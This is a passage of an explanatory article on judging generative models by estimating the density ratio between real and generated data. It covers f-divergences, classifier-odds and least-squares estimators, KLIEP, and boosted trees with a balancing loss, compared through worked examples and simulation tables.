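# Judging generative models by estimating the density ratio between real and generated data

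## What the density ratio says about a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples and then produces new data of the same kind, such as pictures of faces or rows of a census table. A good one should produce each kind of output about as often as it occurs in reality. The density ratio measures this at each point by dividing the probability density of the real data by that of the generated data, so it equals 1 wherever the two agree. Machine-learning researchers developed methods for estimating such ratios to compare any two probability distributions, and have used them to detect outliers, correct for biased samples, and judge generative models.

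The real data come from the real distribution P, which has density p, and the model's outputs come from the model distribution Q, which has density q. The model reproduces the real distribution if P and Q are the same, which means that every set of possible outcomes has the same probability under both.

Synthetic data can match the mean and variance of real data and still fall short of this standard. *A Density Ratio Framework for Evaluating the Utility of Synthetic Data* (Volker, de Wolf and van Kesteren, 2026) illustrates this with a simulation. The "real" data came from a log-normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 2, which has a long right tail and no values below zero. The synthetic data came from a normal distribution fitted to have the same mean and variance. About 24 percent of that normal distribution lies below zero, where real values could never occur.

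### Why looking at samples is not enough

A generated sample is evidence that the model can produce that sample, but not of how often it does so or of what it never produces. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) uses an extreme case to make this point, a lookup table that stores its training images and returns one at random. Every sample looks perfect because it is a real photograph, yet the model gives no probability to any real image it hasn't stored.

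The usual check for memorization is to show each sample beside the most similar training image. Theis and colleagues found this check weak. In one of their examples, shifting a small photograph by two pixels was enough to make a different training image its nearest neighbour, so a model that stores slightly shifted copies can pass. They also noted a harder problem, which is that a model may be able to produce only a small fraction of all plausible images. Looking at samples won't reveal this, because anyone can inspect only a tiny number of them.

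Real models fail like this. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) compared the objects in real photographs of churches with those in pictures made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator that learns by trying to fool a classifier. The GAN had left out people, cars and fences. A church without a fence looks fine, so the omission shows up only across many pictures.

Newer models still have this problem. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) generated training sets with thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025, using 500 images for each of 200 object categories. They trained classifiers on the generated images alone and tested them on real photographs. When the prompt was just the category name, newer models tended to produce worse classifiers, even though their pictures were prettier and followed prompts better.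 Object detectors trained on newer models' images also did worse. A detector trained on real images had an average precision of 20.2 (out of 100), compared with 11.9 for one trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and 3.1 for one trained on images from Qwen-Image (2025). Classifiers trained on real photographs recognised the generated images fairly well, so the individual pictures were realistic enough.

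A narrower distribution is probably not the whole explanation, since Adamkiewicz and colleagues also found that textures and fine detail had deteriorated. They got more varied images by adding detailed captions of real photographs to the category names. Changing the prompts, like changing the model or its sampling settings, gives a different model distribution Q to compare with P.

### The ratio in a five-category example

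The density ratio at a point x is p(x)/q(x), where p is the density of the real data and q is the density of the generated data. Where the ratio is above 1, the model produces too few samples near x, and where it is below 1, the model produces too many. Volker and colleagues give two reasons for putting the generated density in the denominator. This matches the usual form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence (defined below), which has the approximating distribution there, and synthetic data often spread more widely than real data, which keeps the denominator above zero. The second reason applies better to a normal distribution fitted to bounded data than to an image generator that omits some kinds of real images.

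For categorical data, the densities are probabilities. In an example with five categories, P = (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0) and Q = (0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0, 0.10). The log ratio in the table is the natural logarithm of the density ratio.

| Category | Real (P) | Model (Q) | Density ratio | Log ratio | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 | −0.22 | produces somewhat too much |
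| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | produces the right amount |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.69 | produces half of what it should |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | infinite | +∞ | never produces it |
| E | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | −∞ | produces something that never occurs |

The log ratio has the same magnitude whether the model produces too little or too much by a given factor. It is +0.69 where the model produces half as much as it should and −0.69 where it produces twice as much. The ratio is undefined where both densities are zero, but this doesn't matter because no real or generated samples fall there.

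The ratio is also a correction factor. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) describes it as the amount by which one must correct the model's density to match the real one. If 1,000 generated samples fall in exactly the proportions of Q and we weight each by its ratio, the 500 in A count as 400, the 300 in B still count as 300, the 100 in C count as 200, and the 100 in E count as 0. These counts match 1,000 real samples except in D, which weighting can't correct because the model generated no samples there.

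The support of a distribution is the region where its probability is above zero. In the example, the real support is A to D, and the model's is A, B, C and E. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) distinguishes two ways a generator can go wrong: it can produce unrealistic samples, or fail to cover all of the real distribution. Fidelity is how much of what the model produces could have come from the real distribution, and support coverage is how much of the real distribution the model can produce. Both are 0.9 in the example, because the model produces E, which lowers fidelity by 0.1, and cannot produce D, which lowers support coverage by 0.1.

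Category C affects neither figure, which is a serious gap. An experiment in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) shows how large the gap can get. It began with 1,000 generated images of each handwritten digit from 0 to 9, then replaced a growing share of the digits 1 to 9 with extra zeros. Standard precision and recall, which check only supports, did not change until every digit other than zero was gone. The density ratio changes much earlier. If all ten digits are equally common in the real data and the replacement rate is 90 percent, the ratio is 10 for each of the digits 1 to 9 and about 0.11 for zero.

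### f-divergences as averages of the ratio

It is often useful to have one number for how far apart P and Q are. An f-divergence is such a number. To compute one, choose a convex function f (one whose graph never bends downward) with f(1) = 0, apply it to the density ratio at each point, and average the results over the model distribution:

D_f(P‖Q) = Σ q(x) · f(p(x)/q(x)), summed over the points where q(x) > 0.

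For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. Since f is convex and equals zero at a ratio of 1, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero for a perfect model. The formula above leaves out category D, where q is zero. The general definition in *Information Theory* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2023) adds a second term, which is the real probability of the region the model misses (0.10 here) multiplied by the limit of f(t)/t as t grows without bound. This limit depends on f and determines how heavily the divergence penalizes a missing region.

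Three choices of f cover most of what follows. Total variation uses f(t) = ½|t − 1|. The squared Hellinger distance uses f(t) = ½(√t − 1)². The Kullback-Leibler divergence uses f(t) = t log t. Their values in the example, category by category, are:

| Category | Total variation | Squared Hellinger | Kullback-Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ratio 0.8) | 0.05 | 0.003 | −0.089 |
| B (ratio 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
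| C (ratio 2) | 0.05 | 0.009 | 0.139 |
| D (ratio infinite) | 0.05 | 0.05 | infinite |
| E (ratio 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Total | 0.20 | about 0.11 | infinite |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It is also the largest gap between P and Q on any single event. Here that event is "C or D", which has probability 0.30 in reality and 0.10 under the model. All four errors count equally because each is 0.10.

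The squared Hellinger distance has a shorter formula, 1 − Σ√(p(x)q(x)), which gives 1 − (0.447 + 0.300 + 0.141) ≈ 0.11. About nine tenths of it comes from D and E, so it penalizes missing and invented categories much more than wrong proportions. Polyanskiy and Wu leave the ½ out of the definition, which doubles the value to 0.22 and the maximum from 1 to 2.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q is infinite because of category D alone. The other four categories together contribute only 0.05. Because log t grows without bound as the model's probability for a category approaches zero, a single missing category makes the divergence infinite, however rare that category is. If the model produced D once in a million samples instead of never, D would contribute about 1.15. A few thousand samples would not be enough to distinguish these two models, even though the divergence is finite for one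 and infinite for the other. Swapping P and Q also gives an infinite divergence, because of category E.

So the choice of f is a judgement about which errors matter. An example that Theis and colleagues took from earlier work shows how strongly two choices can disagree. Suppose a model produces a perfect sample 1 percent of the time and noise the other 99 percent, and the noise never resembles real data. The density ratio is 100 on the real data and 0 on the noise, which is enough to compute both total variation and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Total variation is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is log 100, or about 4.61, which is tiny beside the differences in log-likelihood between image models, which can run into the thousands. Total variation is the better measure for someone who wants usable pictures, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence suits someone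 who wants the model to give reasonable probability to every real picture, as in data compression.

### Why one number per point is enough

The density ratio reduces an image of many thousand pixels to a single number, yet it keeps everything that an f-divergence measures between P and Q. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (Xu, Wei and Ma, 2025) proves this for distributions with a common support. If every real and every generated point is mapped to its density ratio, the two resulting one-dimensional distributions have exactly the same f-divergence as the original high-dimensional ones, for every f. The same is true for any one-to-one function of the ratio, such as the log ratio or the relative density ratio, 2p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which stays between 0 and 2. *Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (2015) credits much earlier proofs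 of the underlying fact to Kullback and Leibler for their own divergence, and to Liese and Vajda for f-divergences.

The density ratio contains everything about a sample that helps determine whether it is real or generated. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether a player is shown a real or a generated sample, and the player has to guess which it is. If category C is twice as common in the real data as in the generated data, the odds are 2 to 1 that a sample from C is real. The odds would be the same for any other category with a ratio of 2, so knowing which of these categories the sample belongs to would not help the player. Statisticians call a summary with this property sufficient.

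Other summaries usually lose information about how P and Q differ. No transformation of the data can increase an f-divergence (the data-processing inequality), but many will lower it. In the example, merging categories A and C gives a category with probability 0.60 under both P and Q, so its ratio is 1. The two errors cancel, and total variation falls from 0.20 to 0.10. Merging categories with equal ratios would not have lowered any f-divergence.

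The theorem applies to the true ratio. An estimated ratio, like any other function of the data, may assign the same value to points whose true ratios differ.

Even when computed from the true ratio, an f-divergence does not show where the real and generated distributions differ. *Order invariance of the generalized Rosenblatt transform on standard Borel spaces* (2026) notes that an f-divergence depends only on how the ratios are distributed under Q. The paper includes two densities with the same Kullback-Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution, one concentrated in an upper tail and the other scattered over many separate intervals. A histogram of ratios would look the same for both. To find out what a model gets wrong, one has to examine the points with extreme ratios.

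### Estimating the difference instead of testing for it

The traditional way to compare two sets of samples is a two-sample test, which rejects the null hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution if the data are too different for that to be credible. Xu and colleagues doubt that this is the right way to judge generative models, which they consider "definitely quite wrong" whenever the data are complex. With enough samples, the test will reject every one of these models. Awaya, Xu and Ma (2025), in *Two-sample Comparison through Additive Tree Models for Density Ratios*, make the same argument about biomedical studies, where it is often clear that patients and controls differ and the useful question is how.

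To see how quickly a test can reject an imperfect model, suppose that P and Q are known and that n independent samples all come from one or the other. Let h be the squared Hellinger distance between P and Q, defined with the factor ½. Results in Polyanskiy and Wu imply that the best possible test has two error probabilities (mistaking P for Q, and Q for P) that add up to at most (1 − h)ⁿ. For the five-category model, h is 0.11, and 40 samples bring this bound below 1 percent. A far better model, with h = 0.001, takes more samples to reject, but 10,000 bring the bound down to about 0.005 percent. P and Q are unknown in practice, so tests need more data, but a large enough sample still makes any fixed imperfection detectable, however small. A rejection may therefore reflect the size of the sample more than the size of the fault, and a failure to reject may only mean that the sample was small.

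This is a good reason not to stop at a test, but a weaker reason not to test at all. With a few hundred samples, an estimated ratio will stray from 1 even for a perfect model, so one needs a way to tell a real deviation from noise. Awaya and colleagues focus on the ratio itself because it can show whether, where and how two distributions differ, but they add that calling a deviation significant requires a measure of the estimate's uncertainty.

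### Why a ratio can be easier to estimate than a density

Estimating a density in many dimensions is notoriously hard, and Volker and colleagues warn that dividing one estimated density by another tends to magnify their errors. For example, if both true densities at some point are 0.010 and the estimates are 0.012 and 0.008, each estimate is off by 20 percent, but their ratio is 1.5 instead of 1. Volker and colleagues cite extensive simulations in which estimating the ratio directly usually did better. There is often little choice but to estimate it directly, because many generative models are what Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan call implicit, meaning that they provide a procedure for drawing samples but no usable formula for q.

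Awaya and colleagues argue that in most modern applications the ratio is easier to estimate than the density. They point out that a density is already a ratio, with a reference measure as its denominator. People usually choose a uniform measure for mathematical convenience, and it looks nothing like the data. Estimating the density of face photographs therefore means describing everything that distinguishes a face from random pixels. A decent face generator has already learned most of that. If we use the distribution of its output as the denominator instead, the structure common to both distributions cancels, and only the discrepancy remains to be learned. For instance, if a model gets everything right except the distribution of ages, the ratio depends on age alone, however complicated faces are.

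The argument depends on the two distributions being similar. For two normal distributions with variance 1 whose means differ by δ, the log ratio is a straight line with slope −δ, which is simpler than either density. When δ = 0.1, the ratio stays between about 0.8 and 1.2 within two standard deviations of the real mean, so a rough estimate is enough. When δ = 8, the log ratio is still a straight line, but the ratio at the real mean is e³², or about 80 trillion, and a model sample of ordinary size will contain no points near there to estimate it from.

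## Estimating the ratio from two sets of samples

When data fall into a few categories, the density ratio can be estimated by dividing each category's share of the real samples by its share of the generated samples. This fails for photographs or continuous measurements because hardly any value occurs twice, so an estimator has to use information from similar points. The usual methods take n real samples and m generated samples and return a function r̂(x) that estimates p(x)/q(x) at any point x.

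### Turning a classifier's odds into a ratio

The most popular method, according to Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, is to pool the two sets, label each sample "real" or "generated", and train a classifier to predict c(x), the probability that a sample at x is real.

A sample drawn at random from the pool is real with probability n/(n + m) and generated with probability m/(n + m). By Bayes' rule, the probability that a sample found at x is real is

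c(x) = n·p(x) / (n·p(x) + m·q(x)).

The probability that it is generated is m·q(x) divided by the same sum. Dividing one probability by the other gives the odds, and the sum cancels:

c(x)/(1 − c(x)) = (n/m) · p(x)/q(x).

Multiplying both sides by m/n leaves the density ratio alone on one side:

p(x)/q(x) = (m/n) · c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

The factor m/n corrects for the sample sizes. With 9,000 real and 1,000 generated samples it is 1/9, which gives these conversions:

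| Predicted probability of "real" | Odds | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 11 |

Nine tenths of the pool is real, so a prediction of 0.9 adds no evidence that a particular sample is real. If the model were perfect, 0.9 would be the right prediction for every sample. If we didn't correct for the pool's proportions, a perfect model would appear to produce only a ninth as much of everything as it should.

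The table also shows that the ratio is more sensitive to the prediction when the samples differ in size. Raising the prediction from 0.90 to 0.95 more than doubles the ratio. With samples of equal size, a ratio of 1 corresponds to a prediction of 0.50, and raising the prediction to 0.55 increases the ratio only to 1.22.

All this requires c(x) to be an actual probability, so the training loss matters. The usual choice is the log loss, or cross-entropy, which is −log c(x) for a real sample and −log(1 − c(x)) for a generated one. If 90 percent of the samples near x are real, the average loss there is −0.9 log c − 0.1 log(1 − c), which is smallest at c = 0.9. Counting misclassifications would not work, because any c above 0.5 labels every sample near x as real and is right 90 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues warn that training for classification accuracy makes the result sensitive to the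 mix of real and generated samples.

Any classifier that outputs probabilities can estimate the ratio. Logistic regression models the log ratio as a weighted sum of chosen features plus a constant. For two normal distributions with equal variances, the log ratio is a straight line, so the feature x is enough. If the variances differ, the log ratio is a parabola and the classifier also needs x². A neural network learns its own features, which makes it the natural choice for images.

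Particle physicists use such classifiers to compare simulated collisions under different theories. In *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation*, Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara (2026) train a classifier on equal numbers of samples from the two distributions, then rescale the estimated ratio so that its average over the denominator's samples is 1. The true ratio has this property because averaging p/q over Q gives the total probability of P, which is 1. Rescaling corrects the ratio's overall level but, as they point out, does not fix a classifier that is wrong in particular regions.

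It also assumes that the denominator's support covers the numerator's. In the five-category example from the previous section, the average ratio over the model distribution is only 0.9, because the model never produces category D. Rescaling to 1 would raise every ratio by 11 percent, and category B, which the model produces at exactly the right rate, would seem underproduced.

### Fitting the ratio by least squares

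Instead of going through a classifier, one can fit r̂ to the ratio itself. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, start from the squared error between the estimate r̂ and the true ratio r, averaged over the model distribution:

½ E_Q[(r̂ − r)²] = ½ E_Q[r̂²] − E_Q[r̂·r] + ½ E_Q[r²].

Here E_Q means an average over generated data, and E_P an average over real data. The true ratio is unknown, and it appears in two of the three terms. The last term is a constant that doesn't depend on r̂, so the fit can ignore it. In the middle term, the model's density cancels:

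E_Q[r̂·r] = ∫ r̂(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · q(x) dx = ∫ r̂(x) p(x) dx = E_P[r̂].

This is just the average of r̂ over the real data. What remains to minimize is

J(r̂) = ½ E_Q[r̂(x)²] − E_P[r̂(x)],

and sample averages can replace both expectations. Lowering J means making r̂ large at real samples and small at generated ones, and the square keeps it from growing without limit.

For r̂, Kanamori and colleagues use a weighted sum of b Gaussian bumps, called kernels:

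r̂(x) = α₁K(x, u₁) + … + α_b K(x, u_b), where K(x, u) = exp(−‖x − u‖²/(2σ²)).

Each bump has its peak at a centre u and a width set by σ. Substituting this into J gives ½αᵀHα − hᵀα. The entry of the vector h for a given bump is that bump's average height over the real samples. The entry of the matrix H for two bumps is the average of their product over the generated samples. Adding a penalty of ½λ‖α‖² to keep the weights small makes this an ordinary quadratic problem with the solution

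α̂ = (H + λI)⁻¹h.

Some of these weights can be negative, but a density ratio can't be, so the method sets negative weights to zero after the fit. It is called unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF), where "importance" is another name for the density ratio and "unconstrained" means that the fit allows negative weights. An earlier step in the same paper required nonnegative weights during the fit, which needed a slower solver.

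In the five-category example, we can replace the bumps with one indicator per category, which is 1 for samples in that category and 0 for all others. No sample belongs to two categories, so H has zeros off its diagonal. Its diagonal entries are the shares of generated samples in each category, and the entries of h are the shares of real samples. With λ = 0, the estimate for each category is the real share divided by the generated share, which is the same answer as counting.

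With λ above zero, the estimate is the real share divided by the sum of the generated share and λ. If the samples match the true proportions and λ = 0.01, the estimates for A, B and C are 0.78, 0.97 and 1.82 instead of 0.8, 1 and 2. The penalty pulls estimates toward zero, most strongly where generated samples are scarce. Category D, where the true ratio is infinite, gets an estimate of 0.10/0.01 = 10, or 100 if λ = 0.001. Volker and colleagues note that the estimate also stays finite with Gaussian kernels, even where the model produces nothing. A large estimate in such a region indicates that the model is missing something, but its size partly reflects the penalty.

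Kanamori and colleagues place up to 100 kernel centres at randomly chosen numerator samples (here, the real data), because large ratios occur where those samples are common and fitting high values takes more kernels. Adding centres at the denominator's samples didn't improve accuracy in their preliminary experiments. They choose the kernel width σ and λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each setting on samples left out of the fit. This normally requires one refit per sample, but an algebraic shortcut reduces the computation to about that of a single fit.

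One test of uLSIF used two normal distributions whose means differed by 1 in one coordinate, with 1,000 samples from the numerator and 100 from the denominator. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing them gave errors that rose sharply as the number of dimensions increased to 20. uLSIF and logistic regression with Gaussian features had much smaller errors. Their accuracy was similar, but uLSIF took about a fifth as long, including the time spent choosing settings.

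Volker and colleagues applied uLSIF to several one-dimensional distributions, including the log-normal example from the previous section, with 250 real samples each. The average estimate was close to the truth in the middle of the range, but it blurred the log-normal distribution's cut-off at zero because smooth bumps fit sharp edges poorly. In the outer tails, which held about 3 percent of the synthetic distribution, the estimates varied widely and were too low on average.

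### KLIEP and the family of Bregman losses

The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) is closely related to uLSIF. It finds the r̂ that brings r̂(x)q(x) as close as possible to p(x) in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The unknown terms drop out here too, so KLIEP maximizes the average of log r̂ over the real samples while keeping the average of r̂ over the generated samples at 1. This constraint causes the same problem as rescaling a classifier's ratio. With one indicator per category, KLIEP would estimate 1.11 for category B instead of 1, because the model misses category D.

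Least squares, KLIEP and logistic regression all belong to one family, as Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, showed. To get a member of the family, choose a strictly convex function f and minimize

E_Q[f′(r̂)·r̂ − f(r̂)] − E_P[f′(r̂)].

The true ratio minimizes this loss for every such f. But an estimate from finite samples is never exact, and f determines which errors the loss penalizes most. Hines and Miles (2025), in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*, show that the loss gives the most weight to ratio values t where the second derivative f″(t) is large.

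| Loss | f(t) | Weight f″(t) | Weight at ratio 0.1 divided by weight at ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (uLSIF) | t²/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler (as in KLIEP) | t log t − t | 1/t | 100 |
| Log loss, equal class weights | t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) | 1/(t(1 + t)) | 1,000 |

These weights apply to absolute errors. An error of 0.05 is 50% of a ratio of 0.1 but only 0.5% of a ratio of 10, so some extra weight on small ratios is reasonable. However, Zellinger (2024), in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, observes that the usual classification losses favour accuracy at small ratios, although large ones matter more in many applications. Large ratios matter most for finding what a generative model leaves out, and Zellinger gives a recipe for constructing losses that favour them. Least squares already gives them more weight than the log loss does, but a few regions with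 huge ratios can then dominate the fit.

The loss and the type of function used to model the ratio are separate choices. Hines and Miles fitted ratios with boosted trees, neural networks and kernels, using the same losses for each. Poor results with Gaussian kernels are therefore not enough to reject the least-squares loss.

### The balancing loss

Awaya and colleagues see no need for the detour through classification, even when the function is a sum of decision trees, as in many of the best classifiers. Their balancing loss applies to a positive function w(x):

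l(w) = E_P[1/w(x)] + E_Q[w(x)].

The loss is minimized when w is the square root of the density ratio p/q. Each point x contributes p/w + q·w to the loss. By the arithmetic-geometric mean inequality, any two positive numbers a and b satisfy a + b ≥ 2√(ab), with equality only when a = b. If a = p/w and b = q·w, their product is pq for any w, so their sum is at least 2√(pq). The sum reaches this minimum when p/w = q·w, which means w² = p/q. Squaring the fitted w therefore gives an estimate of the density ratio.

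For category C, with p = 0.20 and q = 0.10, the contribution is 0.30 at both w = 1 and w = 2, and reaches its minimum of about 0.283 at w = √2. The name comes from the two parts being equal at the minimum, where weighting real samples by 1/w and generated samples by w gives both sets the same total weight in every region.

Summed over all points, the minimum loss is 2Σ√(p(x)q(x)). Since the squared Hellinger distance is 1 − Σ√(p(x)q(x)), this minimum equals 2 minus twice the squared distance. In the five-category example it is about 1.78, compared with a loss of 2 when w equals 1 everywhere. For any w, 1 − l(w)/2 is a lower bound on the squared Hellinger distance, so minimizing the loss maximizes this bound.

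The inequality also shows how errors affect the loss. If w is k times its best value at some point, that point contributes √(pq)·(k + 1/k), so doubling the best value raises the loss as much as halving it. Because of the factor √(pq), errors hardly matter where either density is close to zero. In category D, where q is zero, the contribution is 0.10/w, which keeps falling as w grows, so no finite estimate is best. The balancing loss is itself a Bregman loss, with f(t) = −2√t. Its weight is ½t^(−3/2), which is 1,000 times larger at a ratio of 0.1 than at a ratio of 10, the same factor as for the log loss.

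### How boosted trees minimize it

A decision tree divides the data space into regions, called leaves, by testing one variable at a time, such as whether age is above 40. Boosting builds a function by adding many small trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Awaya and colleagues represent log w as such a sum, in which each tree adds a constant within each of its leaves. They start from w = 1 everywhere, which means that the real and generated data have the same distribution.

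Their forward-stagewise algorithm then repeats the following steps:

1. Give each real sample the weight 1/w and each generated sample the weight w, using the current w, and divide these weights by n and m.
2. For each leaf of a possible new tree, add up the real weights to get a total a, and the generated weights to get a total b.
3. Choose splits that make the sum of √(ab) over the leaves as small as possible. This is the same as making the Hellinger distance between the reweighted sets as large as possible.
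4. In each leaf, the best correction multiplies w by √(a/b), which lowers the leaf's contribution from a + b to 2√(ab). Apply only a small part of this correction.

Suppose a leaf contains 1,800 of 9,000 real samples and 100 of 1,000 generated ones. At the start, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, so the full correction multiplies w by √2 and the estimated ratio becomes 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, the algorithm adds one hundredth of the logarithm of this correction to log w, and the estimated ratio becomes 1.007. If later trees had the same leaf, the estimate would reach 1.55 after 100 trees and 1.93 after 300. These small steps keep single trees from fitting noise. Cross-validation determines how many trees to add.

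Awaya and colleagues also describe a gradient-boosting version, which uses ordinary regression to fit each tree to the slope of the loss at each sample, then corrects the leaves in the same way. The two versions usually give very similar estimates. A Bayesian version produces many plausible fits instead of one to measure uncertainty.

### Why unequal samples bias a regularized classifier

Boosted classifiers also learn in small steps and stop early for the same reason, so their estimates stay somewhat close to their starting values. AdaBoost, a standard boosting method, typically starts by predicting a probability of 0.5 everywhere. This corresponds to a ratio of 1 when the two sets of samples are the same size. With 9,000 real and 1,000 generated samples, it corresponds to a ratio of 0.11, and stopping early leaves the estimate too close to that value.

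The effect can be large. Suppose the model is perfect, so the correct prediction is 0.9 everywhere, and each step covers 1 percent of the remaining distance in log odds. After 100 steps the prediction has reached only 0.80, which converts to a ratio of 0.45. This would imply that the generated density is more than twice the real density everywhere, which is impossible because both densities must integrate to 1. After 300 steps the ratio would be 0.90.

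Awaya and colleagues demonstrated this bias with two normal distributions and a fixed ensemble of 100 trees. They reduced the numerator's sample from 500 to 100 while increasing the denominator's from 500 to 900. AdaBoost's starting ratio rose from 1 to 9, and its estimates were too high. Boosting with the balancing loss underestimated how far the ratio was from 1 but generally put it on the correct side of 1. They add that the bias is weaker when the number of trees is chosen by cross-validation, because this usually produces larger ensembles.

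The bias comes from the starting point, so it is easy to remove from a classifier. In their supplement, Awaya and colleagues show that weighting each sample in inverse proportion to the size of its set turns AdaBoost's exponential loss into the balancing loss. Starting from the right constant has the same effect. Logistic regression also avoids the bias if its penalty does not apply to the constant term, because it then shrinks toward a prediction of 0.9, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.

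Weighting cannot make up for missing data, however. *From Imbalance to Evidence* (2026), a paper on two-sample tests with very unequal samples, found that weighted classifiers may do better but can still produce outlying test statistics. Tests based on such classifiers become too conservative and miss real differences. If the model is available, the simplest remedy is to generate more samples until the two sets are equally large. This doesn't help when the real data are the smaller set, or when the only synthetic data available are in a released file.

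### Accuracy in simulations

To compare the estimators, Awaya and colleagues simulated pairs of distributions with known density ratios. The two-dimensional pairs differed in one of three ways. In "global shift", one normal distribution was a shifted copy of the other. In "local shift", only one of five clusters was shifted, and in "local dispersion", one of three clusters was narrower. They generated 50 data sets per setting, with either 5,000 samples from each distribution or 9,000 from the numerator and 1,000 from the denominator.

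The tables below give the average squared error of the log ratio, with both sets of samples weighted equally. In each cell, the first figure is for sets of equal size and the second is for sets of unequal size.

| Method, 2 dimensions | Global shift | Local shift | Local dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, balancing loss | 0.025 / 0.049 | 0.036 / 0.068 | 0.105 / 0.130 |
| Forward-stagewise boosting, balancing loss | 0.027 / 0.052 | 0.034 / 0.069 | 0.103 / 0.132 |
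| Bayesian trees, balancing loss | 0.010 / 0.019 | 0.046 / 0.139 | 0.112 / 0.192 |
| AdaBoost odds | 0.043 / 0.107 | 0.047 / 0.118 | 0.121 / 0.180 |
| AdaBoost odds, recalibrated | 0.207 / 0.633 | 1.161 / 1.522 | 1.296 / 2.112 |
| KLIEP | 0.151 / 0.158 | 0.307 / 0.312 | 0.303 / 0.308 |
| uLSIF | 1.121 / 0.482 | 0.388 / 0.389 | 0.149 / 0.198 |

For the 20-dimensional data, the differences were created in four hidden variables, which were then projected onto 20 observed ones in a random orientation, with a little noise added. "Location shift" moved a component holding four fifths of the data, and "dispersion" halved that component's spread along one hidden variable.

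| Method, 20 dimensions | Global shift | Location shift | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, balancing loss | 0.049 / 0.090 | 0.057 / 0.097 | 0.128 / 0.210 |
| Forward-stagewise boosting, balancing loss | 0.049 / 0.097 | 0.059 / 0.102 | 0.137 / 0.213 |
| Bayesian trees, balancing loss | 0.031 / 0.059 | 0.055 / 0.098 | 0.165 / 0.339 |
| AdaBoost odds | 0.061 / 0.139 | 0.070 / 0.173 | 0.137 / 0.264 |
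| AdaBoost odds, recalibrated | 0.488 / 1.208 | 0.160 / 0.600 | 0.534 / 1.706 |
| KLIEP | 0.566 / 0.593 | 0.616 / 0.614 | 0.547 / 0.548 |
| uLSIF | 0.602 / 0.617 | 3.422 / 3.678 | 0.546 / 0.547 |

An error of 0.049 means that the estimated ratio is typically off by a factor of about 1.25, and an error of 0.264 means a factor of about 1.7. For the global shifts, the formulas for the normal distribution show that an estimate of 1 everywhere, which assumes no difference between the distributions, would have an error of about 0.56 in two dimensions and 1.24 in 20. With samples of equal size, gradient boosting eliminated about 96 percent of that error in both cases, while uLSIF's error in two dimensions was about twice that of the constant estimate.

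The comparison between gradient boosting and AdaBoost is the most informative, since both add up trees of the same depth with the same learning rate. Gradient boosting with the balancing loss was more accurate in all twelve settings. In 20 dimensions, its lead was only about 0.01 with equal sample sizes but between 0.05 and 0.08 with unequal sizes. This is consistent with AdaBoost starting from the wrong ratio when the sizes are unequal. Awaya and colleagues attribute the small gap at equal sizes to parts of AdaBoost designed for classification, such as its rule for choosing splits. Both methods were less accurate with unequal sizes, since 1,000 generated samples contain less information than 5,000.

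The Bayesian trees had the lowest error for every global shift, but did worse when the difference was confined to one cluster or was a change in spread. Gradient boosting clearly beat them in six of the twelve settings, and even AdaBoost was more accurate in four: the local shift and local dispersion with unequal samples, and the 20-dimensional dispersion with either sample size. In the worst case, the Bayesian trees' error was 0.339, compared with 0.210 for gradient boosting and 0.264 for AdaBoost. Awaya and colleagues suggest that local differences and changes in spread are hard to estimate from few samples, especially when the ratio changes sharply within a small region or the change runs diagonally to the trees' splits. The Bayesian model also pulls its estimates toward a ratio of 1, which probably adds more error when the difference is sharp and local.

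Recalibrating AdaBoost made it worse in every setting. Recalibration estimates the density of the classifier's scores in each set and divides one density by the other. In four of the two-dimensional settings, it gave infinite ratios for some data sets, which the table leaves out. A numerically stable version removed the infinities, but its average errors were even higher, reaching 50 for the local dispersion with equal samples.

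The kernel methods' poor results should be interpreted more cautiously. Kanamori and colleagues had found uLSIF accurate in up to 20 dimensions for a very similar shift, but they measured errors in the ratio itself, and only at the denominator's samples. Awaya and colleagues measured errors in its logarithm. If the true ratio is 0.1, an estimate of 0.001 is off by less than 0.1 in the ratio, but its logarithm shows a hundredfold error. The kernel methods are prone to this mistake because they use Gaussian bumps, which fade to zero away from their centres. Awaya and colleagues also ran both methods at a software package's default settings, after correcting an error in its KLIEP function. Their simulations, which included no neural networks, therefore show that these defaults estimate log ratios poorly, but not that least squares is a poor loss.

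### Choosing an estimator for the data at hand

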